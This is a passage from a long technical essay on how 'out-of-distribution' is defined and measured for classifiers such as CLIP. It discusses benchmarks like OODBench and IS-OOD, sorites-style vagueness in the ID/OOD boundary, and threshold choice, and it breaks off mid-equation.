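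An obvious remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognized bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Some of their objections count less than others against the error definition. Uncertainty about the label may predict mistakes well even though it is a poor indicator of an input's source. A classifier that is uncertain about a photograph of several objects may well name the wrong one, so a flag can be useful even though the photograph is ID.

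The same difference appears in a language example. Li and colleagues took a model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it on SNLI, which comes from another source, and uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of the SNLI examples as out-of-distribution. If out-of-distribution is defined by source, these are all failures. But SNLI has the same three labels, so an error monitor should accept any example the model answered correctly.

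The network has no label for dogs, so any label it assigns to one is wrong, and a perfect OOD detector and a perfect error monitor would both flag the image. A real detector that uses the network's features would miss many dogs under either definition. Redefining the target as model error settles the dispute over the snowy dog, but it doesn't give the detector any information that the network failed to learn.

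### The threshold under the error definition

For an input with a definite correct answer, the classifier is either right or wrong, and the perfect monitor outputs 0 or 1. A real monitor estimates whether the answer is right from a continuous score, and the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. If these scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, with right answers in place of ID inputs and wrong answers in place of OOD inputs, a lower threshold again catches more wrong answers but withholds more right ones. A clear distinction between right and wrong answers therefore does not determine which threshold to use.

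Jaeger and colleagues include a threshold in their definition of the task, but AURC averages over all thresholds and so does not select one. Guérin and colleagues call threshold selection a complex question and leave it out of their study. For the five monitors that needed a threshold, they used the value that gave the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Finding that value requires labeled test inputs, and F1 does not account for how much harm a wrong answer does or how much work a false alarm causes.

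## What counts as in-distribution for models trained on web-scale data

The definitions so far assume that someone knows what is in the training set. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million image-caption pairs, which OpenAI has not published. The class definition requires a list of training classes, which CLIP lacks because captions can mention anything. Under the source definition, an image is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, which in a loose sense is true of nearly any photograph on the web. The error definition is easier to apply because it only requires labeled test images, though a classifier built from CLIP still needs a list of possible answers before anyone can measure its errors.

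Images with changed conditions are just as hard to label as in-distribution or OOD. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. They easily found images that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur and weather effects. The dog in artificial snow, which BROAD counts as OOD, therefore probably looks much like images in the training data of any web-scale model.

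### The user's list of class names

Researchers mostly respond by defining "in-distribution" relative to something other than the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang et al., 2024) defines an OOD image for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user names. It states explicitly that this definition does not depend on CLIP's training data or on how well CLIP generalizes.

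Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this definition in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" into another, and it is trained to give matching pairs a high cosine similarity. The detector computes Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score, but replaces the logits with the image's similarity to each class name. It therefore needs the class names but no training images.

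Suppose, with made-up similarities, that a user shows CLIP a photograph of a wolf and flags scores of 0.65 or more.

| Names supplied | Similarities to the photograph | OOD score | Status by definition | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, truck | 0.25, 0.21, 0.17 | 0.653 | OOD | Flags |
| wolf, fox, truck | 0.31, 0.24, 0.17 | 0.643 | ID | Accepts |

Both rows use the same photograph and model. Ming and colleagues tested a real version of this swap with two sets of ImageNet classes, one of 10 and one of 20. They chose the second set to include close relatives of the first, such as wolves for dogs. With the 10 classes as ID, the detector missed 5% of the images from the other set at the usual 95% threshold. With the 20 classes as ID, it missed 13%.

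This works only if the list of names stays current. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) studies a system that moves through a series of tasks, each with its own list, so one task's ID images are OOD for the others. If the system pools the names from all the tasks, the miss rate on images from past tasks never falls as the pool grows, because the score is an image's best match to any name, and adding names can never lower it.

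It is also hard to describe "none of these" to CLIP. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports an attempt with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD that used the CIFAR-10 class names preceded by "the opposite of" as the alternatives. The AUROC was 71.9%, no real improvement on using the CIFAR-10 names alone. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, instead trained a text generator to propose names for what each test image might show. Ming and colleagues object that the generator can propose a name that overlaps with the user's list.

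### Showing that images are OOD for the model itself

To test models on images unlike their training data, Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C, which uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph out of tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. Models did worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. The FID, a distance between two sets of image features, was about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, against about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION.

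Both comparisons support Li, Klein and colleagues' claim that LAION-C is "more OOD" than ImageNet-C, but neither gives a distance at which a dataset becomes OOD. The researchers also built in some of the difficulty by strengthening each distortion until either people or a vision model did no better than chance at the highest level. Difficulty also varies widely between distortions. If difficulty is the sign of being OOD, images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares are barely OOD, because one large model pretrained on LAION data classified 88.2% of them correctly, compared with 99.8% of the undistorted images and 24.6% of those with stickers.

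### OODBench

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to classify inputs as in-distribution or out-of-distribution by statistical testing. They don't rely on unfamiliar classes, because nobody can list the classes a web-scale model knows. Instead, each item in their benchmark pairs an image with the name of a common object in it that is either peripheral to the scene or in an unusual form. A typical image would show a bicycle half hidden behind a van, and the model would have to answer whether the image contains a bicycle.

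CLIP and a second vision-language model, BLIP-2, are used to find such pairs by scoring how well each name matches each image. A pair becomes a candidate if its score is below a threshold $T$ or if some other name scores higher. Pairs that both models select form the "hard" subset, and pairs that only one selects form the "simple" subset. After human checks and some random removal, the benchmark has about 40,000 items.

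The value of $T$ determines which pairs count as OOD. On a set of driving images, the hard subset had 9,882 items at $T = 0.05$ and 4,274 at $T = 0.005$. Lin and colleagues chose 0.05 partly because it gave the clearest difference in difficulty between the two subsets. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means they chose the boundary by looking at how a model performed on either side of it.

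Lin and colleagues next checked whether the selected photograph-object pairs overlapped with models' training data. Many open models train on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and OODBench takes some of its images from COCO's validation set. Comparing images directly would show almost no overlap, because the training and validation photographs are different. So the team applied the same selection rule to COCO's training photographs, then looked at 50 open models with public training data. For each selected pair, they searched all the captions, questions and other text attached to the photograph. If any of it mentioned the object, they counted the pair as overlap.

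The overlap rate $r_m$ of model $m$ is the share of selected pairs that overlap. The data count as OOD for the model if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $r_m$ is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Models for which the data are OOD | Estimated share of comparable models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 of 50 | At least 89% |
| 2% | 27 of 50 | At least 39% |

This tolerance is part of the definition, not a detector's threshold. Changing it from 5% to 2% reverses the verdict for 22 models, even though the images and captions stay the same. Lin and colleagues report both values but base their conclusion on 5%, and nothing about the models justifies choosing one value over the other.

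The estimates in the last column also treat the 50 models as independent draws. But seven of the models are different sizes of InternVL2.5 and presumably share most of their training data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The test also measures something narrow. The photograph of the half-hidden bicycle is in the training data, and so are many other bicycles. The pair counts as OOD because no text attached to this photograph mentions this bicycle. That may well be a good sign that the model never learned to connect the two, but the same pair would be ID under both the source and class definitions.

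So far the result covers only COCO's training photographs. To extend it to the validation photographs in the benchmark, Lin and colleagues tested whether the two selections are alike. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two samples, computed from image features and object names together. They split the training selection into random halves many times and took the 95th percentile of the squared discrepancy between halves, $4.47 \times 10^{-4}$, as the limit of ordinary variation. The upper end of the confidence interval for the squared discrepancy between the training and validation selections was $4.21 \times 10^{-4}$, which is below that limit, so they treated the two as equivalent.

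The margin is about 6%, and a somewhat lower percentile could have reversed the result. Even a wide margin would show only that the two selections resemble each other, so the OOD claim depends entirely on the overlap test.

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can search the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, two since-superseded models in the study, so Lin and colleagues looked at the models' behavior instead. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ID pairs to 65.1% on the hard subset, and Gemini's fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. To test significance, they shuffled the ID and OOD labels 2,000 times, and no shuffle produced a drop as large as the real one.

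They also checked whether the drops were similar in size to those of two open models, using the natural spread of the open models' drops as an additional tolerance. GPT-4o passed on all five metrics, but only narrowly on precision, where the difference was up to 9.58 percentage points and the tolerance was 9.62.

The drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the pairs lie outside the training distribution. The selection rule picks pairs that two vision-language models scored badly, so other vision-language models would probably do badly on them too. A half-hidden bicycle is also hard to see, even if the training data contain many half-hidden bicycles. Lin and colleagues distinguish OOD data from hard examples within the training distribution, but both are likely to lower accuracy.

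### How filtering the training data changes CLIP's robustness

When the training data are public, researchers can remove images and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did with LAION in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP vectors. By this measure, 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a common OOD test set for ImageNet classifiers, have near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but 35% of those with no similar image in the training data.

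To test how much this matters, they took a version of LAION with about 200 million images, added ImageNet's training set, and removed every image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image is. This let them use ImageNet to set the similarity cutoff instead of choosing a number themselves. The filter removed 8.3 million images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% without the filter. Based on the usual trend for models trained on ImageNet alone, the expected score was about 14%. Close matches therefore seem to explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

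But the filter kept many sketches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues could not define a sketch exactly, so they did not try to remove every one. They ask, for example, whether tattoos or small drawings on objects in ordinary photographs count.

A year later, a team with some of the same members drew that line anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labeled 19,000 random LAION images as natural if the images kept fine-grained texture, as renditions if their textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if they had elements of both or neither. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, collected 57 million natural images, and trained CLIP on those alone. The table gives this model's average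 accuracy on standard test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from training roughly halved accuracy on renditions but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. Putting clear renditions back was enough to restore the model's accuracy (middle row), so the loss of the ambiguous images doesn't explain the drop.

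The studies differ in training size and test sets, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but their findings do not contradict each other. CLIP is robust to OOD sketches if "OOD" means that the training data contain no close match to the test image, but much less robust if it means that they contain no drawings at all. At least 6.4% of the earlier team's filtered dataset still consisted of renditions, by the later team's count.

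The later definition also depends on a cutoff. At their default thresholds, the classifiers labeled 25% of LAION images ambiguous. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built the natural-only set with stricter thresholds, which aim for 98% precision, and these left 64% of the images ambiguous. Strict thresholds suit the experiment because a few stray drawings could spoil it, but they also mean that most of LAION is neither clearly natural nor clearly a rendition under the rule that decides what is OOD.

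### Language models

Language models raise the same problem because they learn from huge and often undisclosed collections of text. In their review of earlier work, Ming and colleagues list changes of topic or domain and unexpected user requests as the kinds of shift that matter for text. Each is a shift relative to some chosen body of text. If the reference for a bank's chatbot is a file of past customer questions, a request for a poem would be OOD even though the underlying model's training data are full of poems.

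The reference set can be the dataset used for the last stage of training, as in the earlier example where Multi-NLI was ID and SNLI was OOD. Some safety filters use a set of harmless prompts instead. SNLI is public, so it may have been in a language model's web training data. Calling it OOD therefore describes only its relation to Multi-NLI.

### Whether a user-set reference is enough

A defender of using the user's list of labels to define in-distribution can argue that deployment needs nothing more. Suppose a park uses CLIP to count deer and boar in trail camera photographs. If a wolf walks past, the system should flag the picture because both available labels are wrong, even if wolves were common in CLIP's training data. The list is also public, easy to change, and available even when the training data are secret.

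This reply works for the wolf, and with the list the park at least knows what it is asking the model to accept. But the list doesn't make class names more precise, so the Sumatran orangutan is still a borderline case, and the results on Fi-ImageNet-1k show that a vision-language model can still accept many look-alikes.

If an input is ID whenever its class is on a list of names, a deer covered in LAION-C's stickers is ID because "deer" is on the list, although models often fail on such images. A wolf is OOD because "wolf" is not on the list, although CLIP could probably have named it. A detector that followed this definition perfectly would accept the deer and flag the wolf, but its outputs would not show whether either image resembled the model's training data.

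In the dermatology study, the 199 rare conditions were OOD because the classifier had too few examples to learn them. With a vision-language model, a clinic could make all 199 ID by typing in their names, even though the model would have learned nothing new about them.

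## The sorites argument and degrees of shift

A team that picks one of these definitions and applies it consistently will still find some images hard to label. The cause may be ambiguity, uncertainty or vagueness.

Ambiguity means people are using several definitions, as with the dog in artificial snow, and the conflict disappears once each team states its definition. Uncertainty means someone lacks a fact, such as whether the instrument in a photograph is a viola or a violin. Vagueness can remain after everyone agrees on the definition and knows all the facts, as with the moment when baking dough becomes a bagel.

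The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes uncertainty from vagueness by whether further inquiry could settle the question. If nobody can tell by looking at a boy whether he is obese, his mother can calculate his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method would settle the question. People can mistake uncertainty for vagueness. For example, "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends. Similarly, annotators who give up on labeling an image may be missing a fact that someone else could find.

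A speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which sense of a word they meant, but the word may still be vague. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person, and in the second sense some teenagers are neither clearly children nor clearly not. The speaker could replace the ordinary word with a more precise one, called a precisification, by announcing that "child" means anyone under eighteen. According to the encyclopedia, people judge a precisification by how simple and useful it is and how well it fits existing usage, since they cannot check whether it is true. The 100-case rule in the dermatology study is a precisification. It is simple and puts very common and very rare conditions on the expected sides, but a condition with 99 cases is hardly different from one with 100.

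### A photograph that grows brighter

Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in stages and recorded how often a ResNet-34 classified them correctly.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The usual implementation multiplies every pixel value by the factor and caps the results at the maximum, so large factors turn much of the image white. Guérin and colleagues found no clear way to choose the factor at which an image becomes OOD.

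Suppose someone raises the factor from 1 to 4 in 300 steps of 0.01. Each step changes a pixel by at most about 1% of its full range, which people would barely notice. This leads to the following argument:

1. The original photograph, at factor 1, is ID.
2. If the photograph is ID at one step, it is also ID at the next, because a barely perceptible brightening never turns an ID image into an OOD one.
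3. Therefore, the washed-out photograph at factor 4 is ID.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap. In the original version, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. The reasoning also works in reverse. If the washed-out photograph is OOD, and a barely perceptible darkening never turns an OOD photograph into an ID one, then the original photograph is OOD.

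*Sorites Paradox* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The items must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighboring items must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first item and false of the last. Whether "ID" is false of the last photograph depends on how "ID" is defined.

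The argument applies fully if changed conditions count as OOD, as they do in BROAD. BROAD uses only corruptions of the highest severity, which leaves out the middle of the series. Under the class definition, the photograph is ID as long as it shows a dog, so the conclusion that it is still ID may be true at factor 4. But if the brightening continues until the picture is blank, it shows no training class and is OOD. The same argument then applies to whether the picture shows a dog.

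Under the source definition, premise 2 is false at the first step, because the process that produced CIFAR-10 did not include this brightening. This gives a sharp boundary, but it classifies the brightened image as OOD even though nobody could tell it from the original.

The error definition also gives a sharp answer for each photograph, since running the classifier on all 301 versions shows which ones it gets wrong. But the answers vary between photographs. Guérin and colleagues' network recognized one cat at all four brightness levels and mistook one frog for a ship even in the original image. Average accuracy falls by about 56 points over the 300 steps, or roughly 19 more errors per step on 10,000 test images. For whole sets of images, the definition depends on the minimum accuracy the user chooses. A minimum of 80% would make the images at factor 2 ID, and 81% would make them OOD.

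### Replies to the second premise

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular theories of vagueness. Philosophers developed these theories for everyday words such as "heap" and "bald". They apply to OOD detection only by analogy, because researchers can redefine a technical term.

According to the epistemic theory, premise 2 is false because there is a sharp line that nobody can locate. Williamson holds that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap. By analogy, some step in the brightness series, perhaps the one from 1.73 to 1.74, changes the photograph from ID to OOD. Someone who correctly called the photograph ID at 1.73 would not know that it was ID, because they would probably also have called the almost identical photograph at 1.74 ID and been wrong.

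The theory also explains why premise 2 is so tempting. If each of the 300 steps is equally likely to be the one that crosses the line, then any given step has only a 1 in 300 chance of crossing it, and assuming that it doesn't is nearly always safe. The mistake is to assume this of all 300 steps together.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argues that defenders of this view must make it credible that sharp lines exist and explain why nobody can find them. Williamson's answer to the first demand is that the way people use a word fixes its boundary. This is hard to believe for "OOD", since researchers disagree even about whether images with heavy artificial snow count. The support definition fits the theory better, because the process that produced CIFAR-10 either could or could not have produced a given brightened photograph, even though nobody can check. But that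 definition is already precise, so the difficulty is ordinary uncertainty rather than vagueness. In either case, a benchmark builder who accepted the theory could not label the images near the line.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant by Graff Fara in which the sharp line moves with the speaker's interests. Researchers already talk about OOD inputs in a similar way, since a hospital may want to reject a blurry image that an object recognizer should accept. The variant does not specify where the line should be in either case.

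Fine (1975) applied supervaluationism to vague words in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. The theory treats vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning. A vague sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it is false under every one (Dinis, 2017, *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*). Suppose the acceptable cutoffs for "OOD" are those between factors 1.5 and 3. The photograph at 1.2 is then ID, the one at 3.5 is OOD, and "the photograph at 2 is OOD" is neither true nor false. Premise 2 is false because every cutoff has a last ID step, although no step is the last one under all of them.

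Critics find it odd to say that there is a last ID step while denying, for each step, that it is the last. The range of acceptable cutoffs also needs edges, and it is hard to justify starting it at 1.5 rather than 1.49. Philosophers call this second problem higher-order vagueness.

Still, the approach suggests that it is useful to report whether a conclusion holds under every reasonable cutoff. Lin and colleagues partly did this in OODBench by giving results for two tolerances. If those are the only acceptable tolerances, a supervaluationist would call their data OOD for the 27 models that met both, and neither OOD nor ID for the 22 that met only the looser one.

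Degree theories allow a sentence to be partly true. Smith argues that no account of vagueness can be correct without degrees of truth. Suppose "this photograph is ID" falls evenly from fully true (1) at factor 1 to fully false (0) at factor 4, losing 1/300 at each step. In a standard version of the theory, "if A, then B" has the truth value

$$\min(1,\ 1 - a + b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. Each claim that a photograph is ID if the previous one is then has a value of $1 - 1/300$, or about 0.997. Each is almost true, but the small errors add up over 300 steps, and the conclusion is false.

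A degree theorist has to say where such numbers come from. The *Vagueness* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates one possibility with the word "tall". If the threshold for "tall" is normally distributed with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man who is 185 cm tall exceeds it 84% of the time. The degree to which an image is OOD could similarly be the share of annotators who would call it OOD. Even if each annotator had a sharp cutoff, the share would rise smoothly along the series.

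Decock and Douven (2017) instead derive degrees from how concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space. The closest equivalent in OOD detection is to measure how far an image lies from the training data in some feature space.

### The IS-OOD grid

Long and colleagues call labeling images as OOD a sorites paradox, and propose measuring "how much sand has been removed" instead of debating whether the heap is still a heap. They point out that class labels can separate nearly identical images. For example, "African bush elephant" counts as OOD although "African elephant" is an ImageNet class. Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), sorts about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images by how far each is from ImageNet in content and in style.

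To measure the two separately, they start with an image's CLIP features, a list $f$ of $l$ numbers. They multiply it by an orthogonal matrix $W$, which rotates or reflects the list without changing any distances, then cut the result in half:

$$f_{\text{sem}} = (fW)_{1 \ldots l/2}, \qquad f_{\text{cov}} = (fW)_{l/2+1 \ldots l}$$

The first half is meant to describe the content (the semantic part) and the second half the style (the covariate part).

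They learn $W$ from text, because it is easy to change the object in a caption while keeping the style, or the reverse. Take the captions "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a truck". The semantic halves of the two dog captions should be close together, so training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{sem}} = d(\text{dog photo}, \text{dog sketch}) - d(\text{dog photo}, \text{truck photo}) + \alpha,$$

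where $d$ is the cosine distance between semantic halves and $\alpha$ sets how large the gap between the two distances should be. A second loss does the opposite for the covariate halves, so that the two photo captions end up close together. Since CLIP gives matching images and captions similar features, the same matrix should also split the features of images.

The semantic shift of an image $x$ is its distance to the nearest ImageNet image $z$:

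$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_z \, d(x_{\text{sem}}, z_{\text{sem}})$$

The covariate shift uses the other half in the same way. In practice, Long and colleagues used the tenth-nearest image, making the result less sensitive to a single unusual neighbor. They divided each kind of shift into eight levels, giving a grid of 64 cells.

As a check on the split, ImageNet test images were classified by comparing them with the class names. Accuracy was 70.1% with all of CLIP's features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The semantic half therefore keeps most of the information about the object.

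They then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50, using one cell at a time as the OOD data. Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC from the smallest to the largest semantic shift, while GradNorm and RankFeat changed little. GradNorm computes its score from the network's gradients, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before computing the score. The table gives the average change in AUROC points per level, from a straight-line fit. DICE, also in the table, computes the logits from only the most important weights.

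| Detector | Per semantic level | Per covariate level |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | +6.64 | −2.18 |
| Softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 |

Over the seven steps from the first level to the eighth, the fit implies a gain of about 39 points for softmax, 25 for Mahalanobis and 6 for RankFeat. The gains for the top six detectors closely follow a straight line, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. This gives little sign of a level at which images suddenly become detectable, though averaging over so many images would hide small jumps.

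The nearest-neighbor score has the steepest slope, which may be partly because the detector and the benchmark both measure distance to similar ImageNet images, although they use different networks. Despite its steep slope, the nearest-neighbor score had a lower AUROC across all of ImageNet-21K (65.4%) than softmax (68.0%) or ODIN (74.1%).

ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including pixel art and stained glass, with 5,000 images per cell. GradNorm had responded weakly on ImageNet-21K, but on the generated images it gained 2.85 points per semantic level, more than softmax did (2.33), so the weak response is not a fixed property of the method.

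The effect of style also differed between the two sets of images. A greater covariate shift made the ImageNet-21K images harder to detect for every method except RankFeat, but made the synthetic images easier to detect for five of the eight methods. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change in style obscures the content, while an extreme change is enough on its own to make a detector flag the image. The Mahalanobis score gained 2.91 points per covariate level and 2.71 per semantic level, so it responded slightly more to style than to content.

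### Objections to the grid

The grid depends on how CLIP measures similarity. Long and colleagues describe CLIP as a "referee" and assume that it was trained on enough data to judge every image fairly. But when they classified images by the semantic half, accuracy was 43.1% on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C and 67.5% on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes. Noise therefore affects the half that is supposed to describe content, so a noisy photograph of a dog may get a higher semantic level than a clean one. Long and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that CLIP's text and image features do not match perfectly.

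Long and colleagues compare IS-OOD with earlier work by Galil and colleagues, who sorted ImageNet-21K by how hard the images were to detect. They object that this measure of difficulty comes from models trained only on the ID data, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar images. Both approaches use a model to measure how far an image is from the ID data.

Content and style are also hard to separate in real images. The cell with the largest semantic shift and the smallest covariate shift has 898 images, and the cell with the smallest semantic shift and the largest covariate shift has none, while one of the middle cells has more than 840,000. Long and colleagues omit results for cells with too few images. They note that ImageNet-21K has classes such as "snow" and "beach", which count as content there but would be background in many other datasets.

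Part of the 40-point gain probably comes from contamination. The benchmark sorts images automatically, without manual checks, so the lowest semantic levels may include many images that show ImageNet classes, such as an athlete wearing a T-shirt. These images should become rarer as the semantic shift grows, which would raise the AUROC even if the detector were no better at recognizing new classes.

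Long and colleagues chose the boundaries between levels to keep the intervals even and the images reasonably spread out, so two nearly identical images can still land in levels 4 and 5. Mark Sainsbury made a similar complaint about degrees of truth, which replace one sharp line with infinitely many: "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a straight line is a bad model of a circle, but a polygon becomes a better one as it gains sides.

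The reply works fairly well for IS-OOD. Slightly moving a boundary between levels shifts some images by one level but barely changes the overall trend, whereas moving the boundary between ID and OOD turns correct detections into false alarms.

### Other measures of degree

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also measure appearance and meaning separately, but without CLIP. They complain that researchers call datasets "near" or "far" with no measure of nearness that is independent of the model. For appearance, they compare two images' features in several layers of a pretrained network. For meaning, they use the disagreement among $T$ classifiers trained on the same ID data:

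$$\mathrm{MI}(x) \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(x)\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t(x))$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the list of probabilities from classifier $t$, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. If one classifier gives cat a probability of 100% and another gives dog 100% for the same image, the average is an even split and the result is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If both give cat and dog 50% each, the result is 0 because their predictions are uncertain but identical.

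Mukhoti and colleagues used this number to select generated images as near-OOD, which means they look similar to the ID data but differ in meaning. They kept images with values between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for ImageNet. They set the lower limit to reduce overlap with held-out ID images, and the upper limit 0.4 above it. An image with a value of 0.3 would therefore count as near-OOD for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. The value also depends on which classifiers are in the group.

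In a later paper, Long and colleagues argue that the training classes determine which shifts a classifier can detect. Let $\mu_i$ be the average input for class $i$. They define the "Semantic Difference Space" of a linear classifier as all the directions that can be built from differences between these averages:

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \ldots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

A fully trained linear classifier ignores every other direction, so moving an input any distance along one of them doesn't change the output. In a small simulation, softmax had an AUROC of about 51% when the new class differed only in an ignored direction, and 78% to 80% when it differed in a direction the classifier used. The theory for deep networks needs further assumptions, including that the inputs are independent of one another.

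An experiment with dogs shows the same effect in real photographs. Long and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on the same breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 other classes. They tested both on 26 new breeds. Softmax separated new breeds from familiar ones with an AUROC of 74.0% for the first network and 51.4% for the second. The other classes also differed between the two networks, but the result fits the theory, since the second network was not trained to tell breeds apart.

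This counts against using the IS-OOD grid as a universal scale, because the grid gives a photograph of a new dog breed the same semantic shift however a classifier groups dogs into classes. Long and colleagues' later measure does depend on the network. They train a linear classifier on the network's features to separate ID from OOD images, and use its AUROC as the degree of separation. However, this gives one score for a whole dataset and requires examples of the OOD images in advance.

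### Different shifts with the same score

A single number can also fail to distinguish between kinds of shift. Jaziri and colleagues proved that two different kinds of shift can produce the same distribution of scores, and tested how often existing detectors confuse them in practice. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and adversarial attacks, mirror images, photographs with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits as the OOD data. Ten detectors separated these from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84.

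However, the scores for the different kinds of shift overlapped heavily. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to identify the kind of shift from one detector's score, and it was right 32% to 53% of the time, depending on the detector. Random guessing among the five kinds would be right 20% of the time. With the scores of all ten detectors, accuracy rose to 71%.

Their own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. DISC adds different amounts of noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and compares the versions by pixels, structure, texture and several other measures. It also reached 71% on CIFAR-10. The gain there seems to come from using many measures, since ten ordinary scores together did about as well. With ImageNet as ID, DISC reached 62% and the ten scores together only 34%, so the choice of measures also matters.

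The right response to an image can depend on the kind of shift. A user might discard a photograph with a fifth of its pixels missing, but collect photographs of butterflies to add a new class. If both kinds of photograph have the same score, the user cannot choose the appropriate response from the score alone.

Measuring several kinds of shift separately avoids this confusion, but it leaves no single order from "less OOD" to "more OOD". Philosophers have raised the same difficulty for degrees of truth. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. On the IS-OOD grid, an unfamiliar animal in an ordinary photograph has a large semantic shift, and a familiar animal in stained glass has a large covariate shift. The grid does not determine which is further from the training data overall.

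A deployed system must still accept or flag each image. It could accept images with small shifts, send those with moderate shifts to a person and reject the rest, but this requires two cutoffs instead of one. It also requires someone to decide how much a change in style should count compared with a change in content, which depends on what the system is for.

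## Choosing a threshold from costs, base rates and sample outliers

Choosing a cutoff to suit a system's purpose means weighing false alarms against misses. Suppose the skin clinic has settled which conditions count as OOD. If it also knows how much harm each error does, how often OOD cases arrive, and how its detector scores OOD and in-distribution cases, it can calculate the best threshold. If it lacks some of these facts, it has to use rougher methods.

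### The rule that minimizes expected cost

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $c_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. Flagging an input $x$ does harm only if $x$ is ID, so its expected cost is $P(\text{ID} \mid x)\,c_{\text{FA}}$. Accepting $x$ does harm only if $x$ is OOD, so its expected cost is $P(\text{OOD} \mid x)\,c_{\text{miss}}$. The detector should flag $x$ when accepting it would cost more. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that $x$ is OOD are

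$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p(x)},$$

so flagging is cheaper when

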